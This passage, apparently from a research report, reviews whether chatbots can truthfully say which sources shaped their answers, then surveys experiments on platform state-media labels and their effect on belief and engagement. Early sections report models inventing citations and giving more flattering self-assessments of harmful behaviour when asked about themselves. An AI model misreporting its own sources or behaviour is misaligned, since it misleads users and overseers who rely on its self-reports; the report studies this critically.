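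For a more direct comparison, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models predicted whether their internal processing would favour their memory or a text that contradicted it. Simple classifiers that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted this at least as well as the models did.

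If an outside model can predict influence as well as the chatbot can, a second company could write or check disclosures about influence, and users wouldn't have to rely on the developer's own product. However, the good results are for yes-or-no questions about a specified piece of text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong models with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

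### Why training leaves no list of sources

"RELIED ON: none" means only that the supplied text did not decide the answer. If a model learned from Russian state media that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, and would write this with or without the retrieved pages, "none" is correct. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that retrieved documents often overlap with training data. A model could therefore be given a TASS page and correctly report that it didn't need it, even though it learned the claim from that same page in training.

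Reporting that earlier influence is much harder because ordinary training doesn't record it. A publisher's name affects the weights only if it occurs in the text, and later text keeps changing the same weights. In the earlier ten-document example, the model's single weight ends up at 0.4 whether state media or travel sites wrote the favourable documents. A real model has billions of weights and can retain far more, but no single weight holds a fact (*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, 2026), so there is no entry for a fact to which a publisher's name could be attached.

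Models retain some traces of their training. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. With extra training, the model could report which stage a name came from with about 80% accuracy, including for names that the extra training had not covered. But the trace shows when the model learned something, not who published it. It also faded when the researchers mixed the six sets and continued training. A classifier reading the model's internal signals could distinguish the first set from the last more than 90% of the time before the mixing and about 63% of the time afterward, where guessing gives 50%. Pretraining usually mixes text from different publishers from the start.

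Models can also learn how many documents they have seen on a subject. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained models on invented diaries with one to eight entries each, then asked for all of a person's entries. Large enough models trained on enough examples recalled the right number. Smaller ones stopped at random or made up extra entries. This was an easy case for tracing sources, since every entry began with its author's name and a number. A news agency's report may also begin with the agency's name, but a copy on another site may omit it.

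In other experiments, models have described what training did to them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that its code is insecure, though it had not been trained to make such statements. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that makes fine-tuned models report behaviours they have learned. A chatbot might similarly report that it tends to favour Russia's account of Crimea, which would be useful to a reader but would not identify the documents behind that leaning. Training a model with source labels from the start, as in *DebugLM* (2026), can teach it to name where its data came from, but a developer can't add this to a finished model.

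### Why nobody can check the reply cheaply

Checking what a model reports about a training document requires repeating at least part of the training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They swapped selected documents for closely matched ones and kept everything else the same as in the official run.

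Outsiders can sometimes detect whether a model trained on a collection of documents. In one study, thirteen matched pairs of documents were enough for an 80% chance of detection. An auditor might be able to use this method to show that a model had trained on a particular broadcaster's articles. But the method requires comparable articles the model never trained on and a second, almost identical model, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial chatbot. It was also much less reliable for single documents. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites a broad evaluation in which most tests of this kind barely beat chance. These tests all measure whether a model trained on a text, so they can't show whether the text shaped an answer.

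A model's ability to recite a text doesn't prove that it was trained on that text either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model retrained without certain passages could still complete some of them word for word.

The obvious next step would be a version of CREDIT for training sources, but the lack of an affordable test also rules that out. Zhou and colleagues used between 23,000 and 38,000 labelled examples for each of their three main models. A developer could get such labels from the ablation described earlier, at an estimated cost of $12 million for one type of source, but nobody is known to have tried it.

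### What a fluent answer is worth

A chatbot asked which sources it used will usually give a list anyway, because a list normally follows such a question. For an answer about Crimea, it might name Reuters, the BBC and a UN resolution. Those names often appear beside claims about Crimea, so any well-informed writer could reasonably guess them. The list would probably not include the hundreds of thousands of pages with Russian addresses that Dobrovolsky counted, however much they had affected the answer.

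No published test appears to have compared the sources a model lists for a political answer with those that actually shaped it. The nearest evidence concerns academic references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that ten models invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references they gave. *GhostCite* (2026) found that between 14% and 95% were invalid across 13 models. A model can't have learned from a paper that doesn't exist, so at least the invented references were guesses.

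Newer models make fewer such mistakes. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, found that the best models almost never invent the legal sections they cite from memory. This makes their citations more useful for looking things up, but it removes the easiest way to catch a guess. A cited source that exists and supports the answer may still have played no part in producing it, as with the post-rationalised citations described earlier.

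In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) developed a way to distinguish a model's self-knowledge from its general knowledge. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how often they would do things such as give in to a user's pushback. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only weakly with their behaviour (0.24). Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched that behaviour just as well (0.28). Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering, with lower estimates of harmful behaviour. If the same bias affects lists of sources, models will tend to name respected news agencies and leave out state media.

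The same control would work on a chatbot's list of sources. An auditor could show the Crimea answer to a different company's model and ask which sources probably shaped it. If the two lists were much the same, the chatbot's list would contain nothing an outsider couldn't have guessed. To be accurate, an ordinary chatbot would have to say that it can't tell which training sources shaped its answer, perhaps with a link to whatever its developer has published about the training data.

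## Did state-media labels change what people believed

Even a truthful disclosure about an answer's sources would do little good if users overlooked or misunderstood it. The closest evidence comes from studies of the state-media labels that social media platforms began adding in 2018. These studies, mostly of American volunteers, conflict on whether the labels change what people believe.

### How the platforms defined and labelled state media

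YouTube's *Greater transparency for users around news broadcasters* (2018) introduced a notice on videos from news broadcasters that receive government or public money. The notice appeared between the video and its title, linked to the broadcaster's Wikipedia page, and was at first shown only to viewers in the United States. RT's notice read "funded in whole or in part by the Russian government". When Google (2019), YouTube's owner, announced the notices in India, it gave "public broadcast service" as an alternative wording. YouTube's policy, as quoted by 9to5Google, said the notice was not a comment on a government's editorial influence. Funding was therefore the only criterion, and the notice covered the BBC as well as RT.

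Facebook instead labelled outlets "wholly or partially under the editorial control of their government", a definition that Gleicher (2020) set out that June in *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook*. The company looked at an outlet's ownership, funding, newsroom leadership, editorial guidelines and complaints procedures. To avoid the label, an outlet had to show that a law and its own procedures protected its independence, and produce an outside assessment that both worked in practice. The label, such as "Russia state-controlled media", appeared in small grey type above posts in American users' feeds and on the outlets' own pages worldwide. Facebook added it to Instagram posts and profiles that September.

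Twitter followed in August 2020. Its *New labels for government and state-affiliated media accounts* defined state-affiliated media as outlets whose content a state controls through money, political pressure, or power over production and distribution. Users saw a small podium icon and the words "state-affiliated media" in grey under the account name, usually with the country's name. Twitter dropped these labels in April 2023.

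Meta, Facebook's parent company, launched Threads in July 2023 without state-media labels. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, soon found 31 unlabelled accounts with definite or likely ties to Kremlin-funded media. In August, Rosen (2023) announced in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* that Threads had added the labels.

All these schemes had gaps. A ProPublica investigation, republished by NM Political Report, found the notice on China Central Television's news channels but not on four of its sports and entertainment channels. AI Forensics, a group that audits platforms, found that YouTube disclosed Euronews's EU funding to viewers in some EU countries but not in others. Accountable Tech's *As Global Elections Near, Meta's Social Media Platforms Are Failing to Label* (2024) found that reviewers using the Facebook app could see the label on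 an outlet's page only after opening the "about" section. In an experiment, researchers decide who gets a label, so the results measure the effect of labels when they are present, not how often users see them on a real platform.

### Notices on RT's YouTube videos

*State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) reports two experiments on YouTube's notice, with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One group watched a video about birdwatching. The others watched an RT video with no notice, with YouTube's notice below it, or with the same wording inside the video frame for ten seconds at the beginning and end.

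In April 2020, when YouTube's notice was a light grey box, 36% of the people who saw it knew that RT was state-funded, no more than among people who saw no notice. By July, YouTube had made the box blue, and 51% of those who saw it knew, about ten percentage points more than without it. When the notice's words appeared inside the video, 64% knew. The two experiments used different RT videos and different people, so the colour may not account for the whole improvement.

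A Google official told the Committee to Protect Journalists (*Tech platforms struggle to label state-controlled media*, 2020) that the aim of the labels was "not to dissuade people from viewing content" but to let them know it came from a government channel. The blue notice achieved that aim for about one viewer in ten. About four in ten already knew, and nearly half still didn't know after watching a video with the notice directly below it.

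The evidence that the notice also protected viewers from RT's message is weaker. In the July video, RT accused elite news organisations of inventing stories about Russian interference in the 2020 election. People who watched it without a notice had 5% less trust in outlets "like CNN and NBC" than those who watched the birdwatching video. The drop was smaller when viewers saw YouTube's notice and disappeared when the wording was inside the video.

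But these results compare each group with the birdwatchers, not labelled viewers with unlabelled ones. The drop without a notice was statistically significant at the usual 5% level and the drop with YouTube's notice narrowly missed it (p = 0.08), but the two drops could still be almost the same size. People who saw YouTube's notice also watched on YouTube itself, with recommended videos alongside, while everyone else watched a copy embedded in the survey. The result for the wording inside the video is more convincing because those viewers and the unlabelled group both watched embedded copies.

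People who saw YouTube's notice about RT also expected to put less trust in news from social media and in outlets they didn't often encounter. Small local newspapers with no government funding are unfamiliar to most people too, so some of this suspicion would fall on honest publishers.

### Alerts on accounts that hid their origin

*Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* (Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck, 2021) found larger effects with a more conspicuous warning. In October 2020, the researchers showed 1,483 Americans a post based on real disinformation about the coming presidential election. Democrats saw a claim that Republicans were suppressing votes, and Republicans saw a claim that Democrats were committing voter fraud. The post looked like a tweet or a Facebook post, whichever platform the person preferred. Some people saw a prominent warning symbol next to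 the post, with an alert such as "Determined by Twitter to be a Russian government account". Others saw an alert that mentioned a foreign government without naming it, and the rest saw no alert.

Among Democrats who preferred Twitter, the Russian alert reduced the probability of calling the post truthful by 23.2%, and the general alert reduced it by 26.4%. For Republicans on Twitter, the reductions were 8.3% and 16.8%. On Facebook, the Russian alert reduced belief among Democrats by 18.6%, but the general alert did not significantly affect them, and neither alert significantly affected Republicans.

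The Twitter figures come from small groups. The study's *Experimental conditions and subjects appendix* (2021) lists between 156 and 185 people in each of the six Facebook groups, which leaves about 71 for each of the six Twitter groups. If people normally had a 50% chance of believing a post, two groups of that size would differ by eight percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance alone. The Republicans' response to the Russian alert is therefore weak evidence, although the drops of more than 20% among Democrats are harder to attribute to chance.

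Unlike a label on RT, these alerts also revealed that a foreign government was impersonating ordinary Americans. Readers may have reacted to the deception as much as to the government behind it. The closest equivalent among state media would be a label on an outlet that hides its owner, such as In The Now, an RT subsidiary that Nassetta and Gross describe as looking like any other short-video news service.

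### The 2022 Twitter experiment

*State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available evidence on how a real label affects belief. The researchers tested Twitter's tag in the form the platform then used. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards.

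In May 2022 the researchers recruited 2,555 Americans, again through Mechanical Turk, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Everyone read the same 16 tweets one at a time and rated the main claim of each from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). Ten tweets carried the names of independent sources. The other six, three true and three false, carried the name of the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper whose name doesn't reveal its country. Only 12.6% of participants said they had heard of it, while 12.3% said they had heard of a newspaper the researchers had made up. Two of the false claims were that no genocide took place in Srebrenica and that anti-extremism measures had liberated Uyghur women in Xinjiang.

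Three groups saw Twitter's grey tag on the *Global Times* tweets. The tag named China for one group, Serbia for another, and no country for the third. The Serbia tag was deliberately false, as the researchers explained to participants afterwards. The fourth group saw a larger, blue "False information" label from fact-checkers below each false tweet, and the fifth saw no labels. The table gives each group's average rating of the three false *Global Times* claims, and the share of people who later recalled seeing only that type of label.

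| Label | Average belief in the false claims | Recalled the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.92 | – |
| "China state-affiliated media" | 1.99 | 14.6% |
| "Serbia state-affiliated media" | 1.98 | 31.3% |
| "State-affiliated media" | 1.92 | 25.2% |
| Fact-check label | 1.73 | 52.1% |

Average belief was 1.96 across the three tagged groups and 1.92 without any tag. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the tags raised belief by an estimated 0.031 points (95% confidence interval −0.028 to 0.091). If the tags reduced belief at all, they probably did so by less than 0.03 points. The fact-check label reduced belief by 0.19 points, so the experiment was large enough to detect a useful effect, but it found no such effect from the tags.

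Two features of the design may have made any effect of the state-media labels look smaller. People already considered the false claims "not very accurate" without a label, so belief had little room to fall, though it did fall with the fact-check label. The survey also repeated each claim in the question below the tweet, so a participant in a hurry could have rated it without looking at the tweet or its label.

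The tags didn't measurably lower belief in the true tweets or trust in the *Global Times*, probably just because they had little influence on anyone. If they had made people doubt the false tweets, the lack of effect on the true ones would have been good news, because it would have meant that people could tell the two apart.

Labels can also affect how people judge posts that don't carry them. Readers who assume that a platform labels everything suspicious may take a missing label as a sign that a post is true, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Betzer and colleagues found no evidence of this effect, but they tested for it only with the fact-check labels, by checking whether people who had seen them on false tweets rated true tweets as more accurate. Their experiment doesn't show whether a state-media tag on one outlet makes people trust untagged outlets more.

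### Whether readers notice the label

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is visibility. Arnold and colleagues used a prominent warning symbol, and Nassetta and Gross found the strongest protection when the wording was inside the video. Twitter's tag was small and grey, and most of the people who saw it couldn't recall it a few minutes later. Even the recall figures are too generous, because 11.0% of the people who had seen no labels also "recalled" a state-media tag. Inattention to the tweets themselves wasn't the reason, since 84.2% of participants could pick out a tweet they had read from a list. (In the China group, a mistake probably lowered recall further. One *Global Times* tweet had no tag, and a tweet from another source carried a fact-check label.)

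Research on other warnings has found similar results. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2021) describes a laboratory study in which people routinely ignored warnings displayed beside the content, but noticed warnings that interrupted them before they reached a page and responded by looking for other sources. Tech Policy Press's *Researchers query misinformation and interventions to address it* similarly reports that the small badges NewsGuard uses to rate news sites may be too subtle to change how credible people find a source.

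But visibility probably isn't the whole explanation, because a rough calculation from Betzer and colleagues' figures suggests that the tag also had less effect on the people who noticed it. In the fact-check group, 52.1% recalled the label, compared with 2.7% of people who had seen none, so about 49% of the group had really noticed it. If only those people changed their ratings, they must have lowered them by about 0.39 points each to bring the group's average down by 0.19. By the same reasoning, about 20% of the Serbia group noticed its tag, and an equally strong reaction would have lowered that group's average by 0.08. The confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 0.025, so people who noticed the tag reacted at most about a third as strongly as those who noticed the fact-check label. Recall at the end of a survey is a crude measure of noticing, but the gap is wide enough to suggest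 that a bigger tag wouldn't have matched the fact-check label's effect.

### Which country the label names

A state-media label only identifies which country's government backs a publisher, so its effect should depend on what readers think of that country. Tao and Horiuchi (2023) tested this in an unpublished paper, *Can you spot misinformation?*. According to Betzer and colleagues' summary, labels for authoritarian countries' media had no effect on how accurate people thought a post was, while labels for democratic countries' media, such as Canada's and Japan's, made posts seem more accurate. Readers may have taken the label to mean something like "national public broadcaster", which is often a recommendation in those countries.

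The Jerusalem Post's *Labeling Facebook accounts as state media results in reduced engagement* describes an experiment by Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski (2023) with 1,200 Facebook users in the United States. The researchers were mainly interested in engagement, but they also found that labels naming China or Russia made participants less likely to believe headlines. The labels worked only on people who noticed them and worked better for countries that Americans disliked.

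Betzer and colleagues expected the same pattern but didn't find it. Only 19.1% of their participants had a favourable opinion of China, compared with 40.7% for Serbia, yet the China and Serbia tags had almost identical effects. Participants' opinions of the country made no measurable difference either. This is only weak evidence that the country doesn't matter, because a tag that few people read can't have much effect whichever country it names.

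It also made no difference whether a false claim served the interests of the country on the tag. A reader who saw "China state-affiliated media" above a flattering claim about Xinjiang had good reason to be suspicious, but the tweet didn't mention that Xinjiang is in China, so some participants may not have made the connection.

### Whether "state media" sounds like a warning

People may also notice the label and know the country, but still not realise they should be more careful. Before seeing any tweets, 33.2% of participants in the Twitter experiment said they trusted "state-affiliated media" a moderate amount or a great deal. Some may have been thinking of a public broadcaster like the BBC, and others may not have known what the term meant.

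The tags seem to have backfired for this third of the sample. The China tag raised belief in the false claims by 0.123 points and the Serbia tag by 0.125, roughly two-thirds as much as the fact-check label lowered belief across its whole group. The China tag's effect was 0.216 points more positive for this third than for people who had no trust in state media. The average of almost zero may therefore combine small effects in opposite directions. Betzer and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs replication, but it fits Tao and Horiuchi's result for democratic countries. In both cases, a label the platform meant as a caution may have worked as an endorsement.

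A fact-check label is much less open to interpretation, since "False information" is a verdict on the claim itself. Betzer and colleagues cite Clayton and others (2020), who found that "rated false" reduced belief more than the vaguer "disputed" did. But the Twitter labels differed in more than wording, because the fact-check label was also bigger, blue, and below the tweet instead of under the account name. To separate the effects of wording and design, researchers would need to test a state-media label of the same size, colour and position. It would also be useful to test a label that explains the term, for instance by adding that the government controls what the outlet publishes.

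Fact-checkers have to examine every claim, while a platform can label an outlet once and cover everything it posts. But state media publish plenty of accurate reports, so a fact-check is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether one claim is true. It doesn't show who has an interest in the claim, however. In the Twitter experiment, fact-check labels lowered belief in the false claims without changing trust in the *Global Times*.

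### How long an effect lasts, and for whom

Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes. In *Effects of state-sponsored political posts on perceived credibility and persuasion*, Shen, Shoenberger and colleagues (2025) asked people about political posts immediately and again after a delay. At first, people found posts from state-controlled media less credible and less persuasive than posts from a non-governmental organisation, but the difference shrank over time. This may be because people remember a claim for longer than they remember who made it. The experiment didn't compare the same source with and without a label, so it doesn't show how quickly a label's effect fades.

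Evidence from outside the United States is scarce. *Debunking and exposing misinformation among fringe communities* (2024) reports a field experiment in German Facebook groups, but it measured how much members consumed from two misinformation sources rather than what they believed. The American results may not hold where people feel differently about state media. If the labels do raise belief among people who trust state media, the same wording could do more harm where most people trust it.

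## Did state-media labels change engagement

Engagement is what people do with a post, such as liking, sharing or commenting on it, or following the account behind it. A label can change engagement without changing belief. Someone who believes a *Global Times* report may still not want friends to see them sharing something marked "China state-affiliated media". People may also share a report they think is nonsense, as a joke. *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024) explains that platforms use engagement to decide what to show next, and that users tend to take a high count as a sign that a post is reliable. If a label deters even a few people from liking a post, fewer strangers may see it.

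Several studies of real accounts found that engagement fell after platforms introduced state-media labels, and it rose sharply after Twitter removed them. But Twitter also stopped recommending the accounts it labelled, and later started again, so much of the change may not have come from readers reacting to the label.

### Fewer viewers or less interested ones

A post's likes depend on how many people see it and what share of them like it. If 10,000 people see a post and 1% like it, it gets 100 likes. If a label puts off a fifth of the people who would have liked it, it gets 80. If nobody notices the label but the platform shows the post to only 8,000 people, it also gets 80. An outsider who can only count likes can't tell which of these caused the 20% fall.

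Twitter introduced the labels and stopped recommending labelled accounts in the same August 2020 announcement, CPJ reported. According to NPR's *Twitter once muzzled Russian and Chinese state propaganda. That's over now* (2023), users who didn't follow RT could no longer find its account by typing its name into the search bar.

In April 2022 Twitter also stopped recommending Russian government accounts. Many of these probably had labels already, because the 2020 policy covered foreign ministers, ambassadors and other official spokespeople. White (2022), a Twitter policy executive, reported in a letter to members of the European Parliament that views of these accounts fell by 49% and engagements per tweet by about 25%. These were early results from a company defending its policy, and interest in the accounts may have been falling anyway. Still, they suggest that a platform can cut engagement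 by about a quarter through ranking alone.

Dividing likes by views only partly solves the problem. If the Russian government accounts tweeted as often as before, their engagement per view rose by almost half (0.75 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.47), presumably because most of the people who still saw the tweets were followers. That shift toward followers could hide the effect of a label that discouraged readers from engaging.

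Another of Twitter's figures is harder to interpret. NPR reports that a controlled experiment by the company found that filtering reduced the reach of Russian state media tweets by 30%. White reports the same reduction for tweets by any user that linked to Russian state media. Twitter had both labelled those tweets and stopped recommending them, so White's figure doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The figure also measures how many people saw the tweets, not how they reacted.

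### Two experiments on Facebook users

Randomised experiments avoid the ranking problem because the researchers show the same posts to people with and without the label. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* (Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski, 2023) reports two such experiments on Facebook's label. The second, larger one had 2,000 participants, all Facebook users in the United States, according to Engadget's *Facebook's 'state-controlled media' labels appear to reduce engagement*.

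As with belief, labels naming Russia or China made people less willing to engage with posts only if they noticed the label. In the second experiment, a label naming a country that people viewed positively, such as Canada, could make them more willing to engage. Participants were more likely to notice the labels when the researchers told them about the labels and tested them on the meaning.

The experiments measured what people said they would do, and people who tell a researcher they wouldn't share Russian propaganda might still share it. Also, people who notice a small grey label may be more attentive, or more wary of Russia, than people who miss it, so the label may not explain all of the difference between them.

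Moravec and colleagues also compared real engagement before and after Facebook introduced the labels in June 2020. Shares of labelled posts fell by 34% and likes by 46%. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from the labels and how much from Facebook's news feed, whose workings are secret. Gleicher records that Facebook also began blocking state-controlled outlets' adverts to Americans on 17 June, less than two weeks after the labels appeared. Adverts reach people who don't follow an outlet, so the outlets probably lost some likes and shares because of the block.

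The label may not have caused the whole 46% fall in likes. In the experiments, it affected only people who noticed it, and Wolczynski suggests that many Facebook users probably didn't, because Facebook had introduced it quietly. For the label alone to cause the fall, nearly half of the people who would otherwise have liked a post would have had to notice the label and then decide not to like it.

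### Chinese outlets on Twitter

Liang, Zhu and Li (2023), in *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing*, analysed 49,126 tweets that 30 Chinese media accounts posted before and after Twitter's labels. Sharing fell as soon as the labels appeared and stayed lower, particularly for political content.

The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese journalism, made a simpler comparison. It averaged likes and retweets per tweet for 33 labelled accounts over the 50 days before 6 August 2020 and the 50 days after. Engagement fell by more than 20% for the three accounts with the most followers, those of the broadcaster CGTN, the news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. The *Global Times* got 31% fewer likes. Twitter later reported a similar fall of 25% for Russian government accounts after it changed their ranking. The ranking change could therefore explain most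 of the Chinese outlets' decline, even if no reader looked at the label.

The China Media Project acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of Twitter's policy changes from one another, or from the effects of a quieter period for Chinese news. It also left out unusually popular tweets and did not adjust for changes in follower numbers.

Some accounts did better after Twitter labelled them. iPanda, which belongs to the state broadcaster CCTV and posts almost entirely about giant pandas, gained more than 50% in both likes and retweets. Twitter allowed iPanda to advertise but said the account hadn't done so since the labels appeared. *Sixth Tone*, a state-owned magazine known for some in-depth reporting, got 6% more likes but a third fewer retweets. This may be because a retweet shows the labelled post to the user's own followers, while a like is less conspicuous.

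Sharing fell more for political tweets than for other tweets, which is the best sign in the Twitter data that readers reacted to the label. Twitter's recommendation rule applied to whole accounts, so on its own it should have reduced sharing of both kinds by similar amounts, whereas readers have more reason to distrust a Chinese newspaper about Xinjiang than about pandas. But political tweets may also have depended more on recommendations to reach people outside an account's usual audience, in which case the rule would have produced the same pattern.

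### Comments under YouTube videos

Engagement can also be hostile, which counts of likes and shares don't show. Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini (2023), in *Look Who's Watching*, read 8,071 comments under 88 YouTube videos from Al Jazeera English, CGTN, RT, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World and Voice of America. They chose the most discussed videos from the three days before and the three days after YouTube introduced its notice on 2 February 2018, and classified each comment as supportive, critical or neutral.

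They also compared likes per 1,000 views, which removes the most direct effect of ranking. The rate fell for all five channels, but only RT's drop, from 18.4 to 7.1, was statistically significant. Even that result is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests, because the reported test statistic, −1.99, would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.05. With five channels tested, at least one would reach 0.05 by chance about 23% of the time.

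The share of critical comments rose from 27.9% to 44.8% for TRT World but fell from 34.6% to 25.4% for Al Jazeera English and from 19.6% to 16.1% for RT. The paper's regression implies that criticism of RT as a source fell much more sharply, from about 9% of comments before the notice to about 3% afterwards.

Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that RT has two audiences. Casual viewers gave fewer likes after seeing the notice, while loyal viewers, who write more of the comments, dismissed it or became more supportive of the channel. TRT World was newer and less widely known as a government outlet, so its viewers learned more from the notice. Another possibility is that some critics stopped pointing out that RT was Russian because YouTube already did.

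The news may explain the comments just as well as the notice does. The videos before the notice covered Donald Trump's State of the Union address, and those after it covered the shooting down of a Russian pilot over Syria, which was likely to draw sympathy for Russia. Each channel contributed only about nine videos on each side of the date, so one heated discussion could shift a channel's result. The statistical tests treat every comment as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

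The study also had no unlabelled channel for comparison, and only viewers in the United States saw the notice. The researchers collected comments for up to a month, so some comments on the "before" videos probably came from people who had already seen the notice on that channel. That overlap would make any real effect look smaller.

### New labels after the invasion of Ukraine

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Twitter extended its labels to tweets that linked to Russian state media and to the personal accounts of more journalists at those outlets. Retweets of the journalists had been rising, but after that date they levelled off and then dropped below their earlier trend. Retweets of the outlets' own accounts, most of which had carried labels since 2020, didn't start to fall until 3 or 4 March.

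The difference in timing suggests that Twitter's new policy reduced engagement with the journalists, because the outlets faced the same war and news but their engagement didn't fall immediately. The outlets' decline began when Twitter withheld RT's and Sputnik's accounts in the EU and Russia restricted access to Twitter. But Twitter stopped recommending the journalists when it labeled them, so either change, or both, could explain the drop in their engagement.

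### When Twitter removed the labels

Twitter reversed both measures in spring 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. The reversals are more informative than the introduction because they came about three weeks apart.

In *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change*, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, tracked engagement and follower numbers for 42 accounts belonging to RT, CGTN and Iran's PressTV. It used 146,666 tweets from 1 January to 19 April. Several large accounts that had been losing followers for months began gaining them at almost the same time. This happened on 28 March for RT's main English and Arabic accounts and on 29 March for CGTN America and PressTV. DFRLab concluded that Twitter had changed its algorithm around 29 March.

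Other evidence supports that date. A Voice of America reporter found at the end of March that Twitter was recommending Chinese state accounts he didn't follow. Semafor's *Twitter is no longer policing Russian and Chinese state-backed media* (2023) reported on 5 April that such accounts were back among the top search results, and suggested that a technical fault at a company short of engineers might be the cause. Two former employees later told NPR that Twitter had made the change deliberately. On the evening of 6 April, Twitter deleted the sentence in its rules that promised not to recommend state-affiliated media. The account labels stayed until 20 or 21 April.

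| Period in 2023 | Recommendations | Account labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until about 28 March | Blocked | Shown |
| About 29 March to 20 April | Allowed | Shown |
| From 21 April | Allowed | Removed |

The accounts began to recover while their labels were still in place, so the recovery can't have been a reaction to the labels' removal. DFRLab's data end before the labels disappeared, so they show the effect of ranking but don't provide an estimate of the effect of labels.

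Even the ranking effect was uneven. Six of CGTN's accounts and two of RT's smaller ones kept losing followers, and DFRLab found no clear reason why some accounts benefited and others didn't. The accounts that grew gained few followers relative to their totals. RT's Arabic account went from just under 5.23 million followers on 1 January to just over 5.24 million in April (Klepper, 2023, *Twitter changes stoke Russian, Chinese disinformation*). Engagement with RT's main English account had started to climb earlier in March, before the apparent ranking change.

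The figure that most directly concerns the labels comes from NewsGuard's *X's Unchecked Propaganda* (Sadeghi, Brewster and Wang, 2023), which counted likes and reposts for 12 English-language accounts, four each from Russia, China and Iran. The accounts received 2.93 million in the 90 days up to 20 April and 4.98 million in the next 90 days, a rise of 70%. The number of posts rose by less than 1%, so more frequent posting doesn't explain the increase. RT accounted for about 1.2 million of the 2.05 million extra interactions, while engagement with the *Global Times* grew by only 26%.

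Sadeghi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the removal of the labels, though they also say that Twitter's algorithm had begun to promote the accounts. Their comparison can't separate the two effects. During the 90-day "before" period, Twitter blocked recommendations of the accounts for about 67 days and allowed them for about 23.

By a rough calculation, the labels might explain a rise of about 39%. Klepper reports that Reset, a London non-profit, found that views of Russian state media accounts rose by 33% within weeks of Twitter's changes. If the ranking change raised engagement with all 12 accounts by the same 33% from 29 March, average engagement over the first 90 days would be about 8% above its old level. A further 70% rise would bring it to 84% above the old level, which is about 39% higher than the ranking change alone would produce.

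The missing labels may explain part of that 39%, but other factors could have contributed. Nine of the 12 accounts had the paid subscription, which Twitter was rewarding with better placement. The effect of recommendations may have grown over several months as new followers saw and shared more posts. The second period also included the Wagner group's mutiny in Russia in June, which must have led many people to look for Russian news.

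A better test would compare the three weeks before 21 April with the three weeks after, because Twitter was recommending the accounts throughout both periods. If engagement jumped on the day the labels disappeared, the labels had probably been reducing it. Neither DFRLab nor NewsGuard published that comparison. The test would still be imperfect, since Semafor found that the "Stay informed" notices on tweets linking to state media had already disappeared by early April.

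### How much was readers' own choice

Readers do respond to some labels. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) studies how sharing is affected by Community Notes, which are comments that X attaches to misleading posts. It cites earlier experiments in which warnings about false news reduced sharing by 25% to 46%. In *What's in a Label?* (2025), a randomised trial with 1,187 people, Jose, Geeng and colleagues marked posts that used propaganda techniques such as emotional appeals or faulty reasoning. People were 2.4 times less likely to say they would share the marked posts. But these labels, like fact-checks, are criticisms of a post's content.

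A platform could measure the effect of a state-media label directly by showing it to a random half of its users and ranking the posts the same way for everyone. No platform appears to have published such a trial, though platforms can run trials on this scale. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 200,000 users. They tested making posts less visible rather than labelling them.

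The best available guide to a label's effect on engagement is how many people notice it. In the 2022 experiment with Twitter's tags, recall figures suggest that about 20% of participants actually noticed the Serbia tag and only about 4% the China tag, although a mistake in the China group probably lowered its figure. If half the people who notice a tag decide not to like a post they would otherwise have liked, likes would fall by 10% with the Serbia tag and 2% with the China tag.

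By those numbers, the label itself would explain between a tenth and a half of a 20% fall like the one the largest Chinese accounts saw in 2020. The true share could be higher, because regular users see the label repeatedly and may come to notice it. It could also be lower, because many people who like a state outlet's posts already follow it and know who runs it. Ranking probably explains most of the rest on Twitter, which openly restricted labelled accounts. The fall on Facebook was larger and its cause is less clear, but the label is unlikely to have caused most of it, because many users overlooked it.

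## Whether labels would work on AI answers

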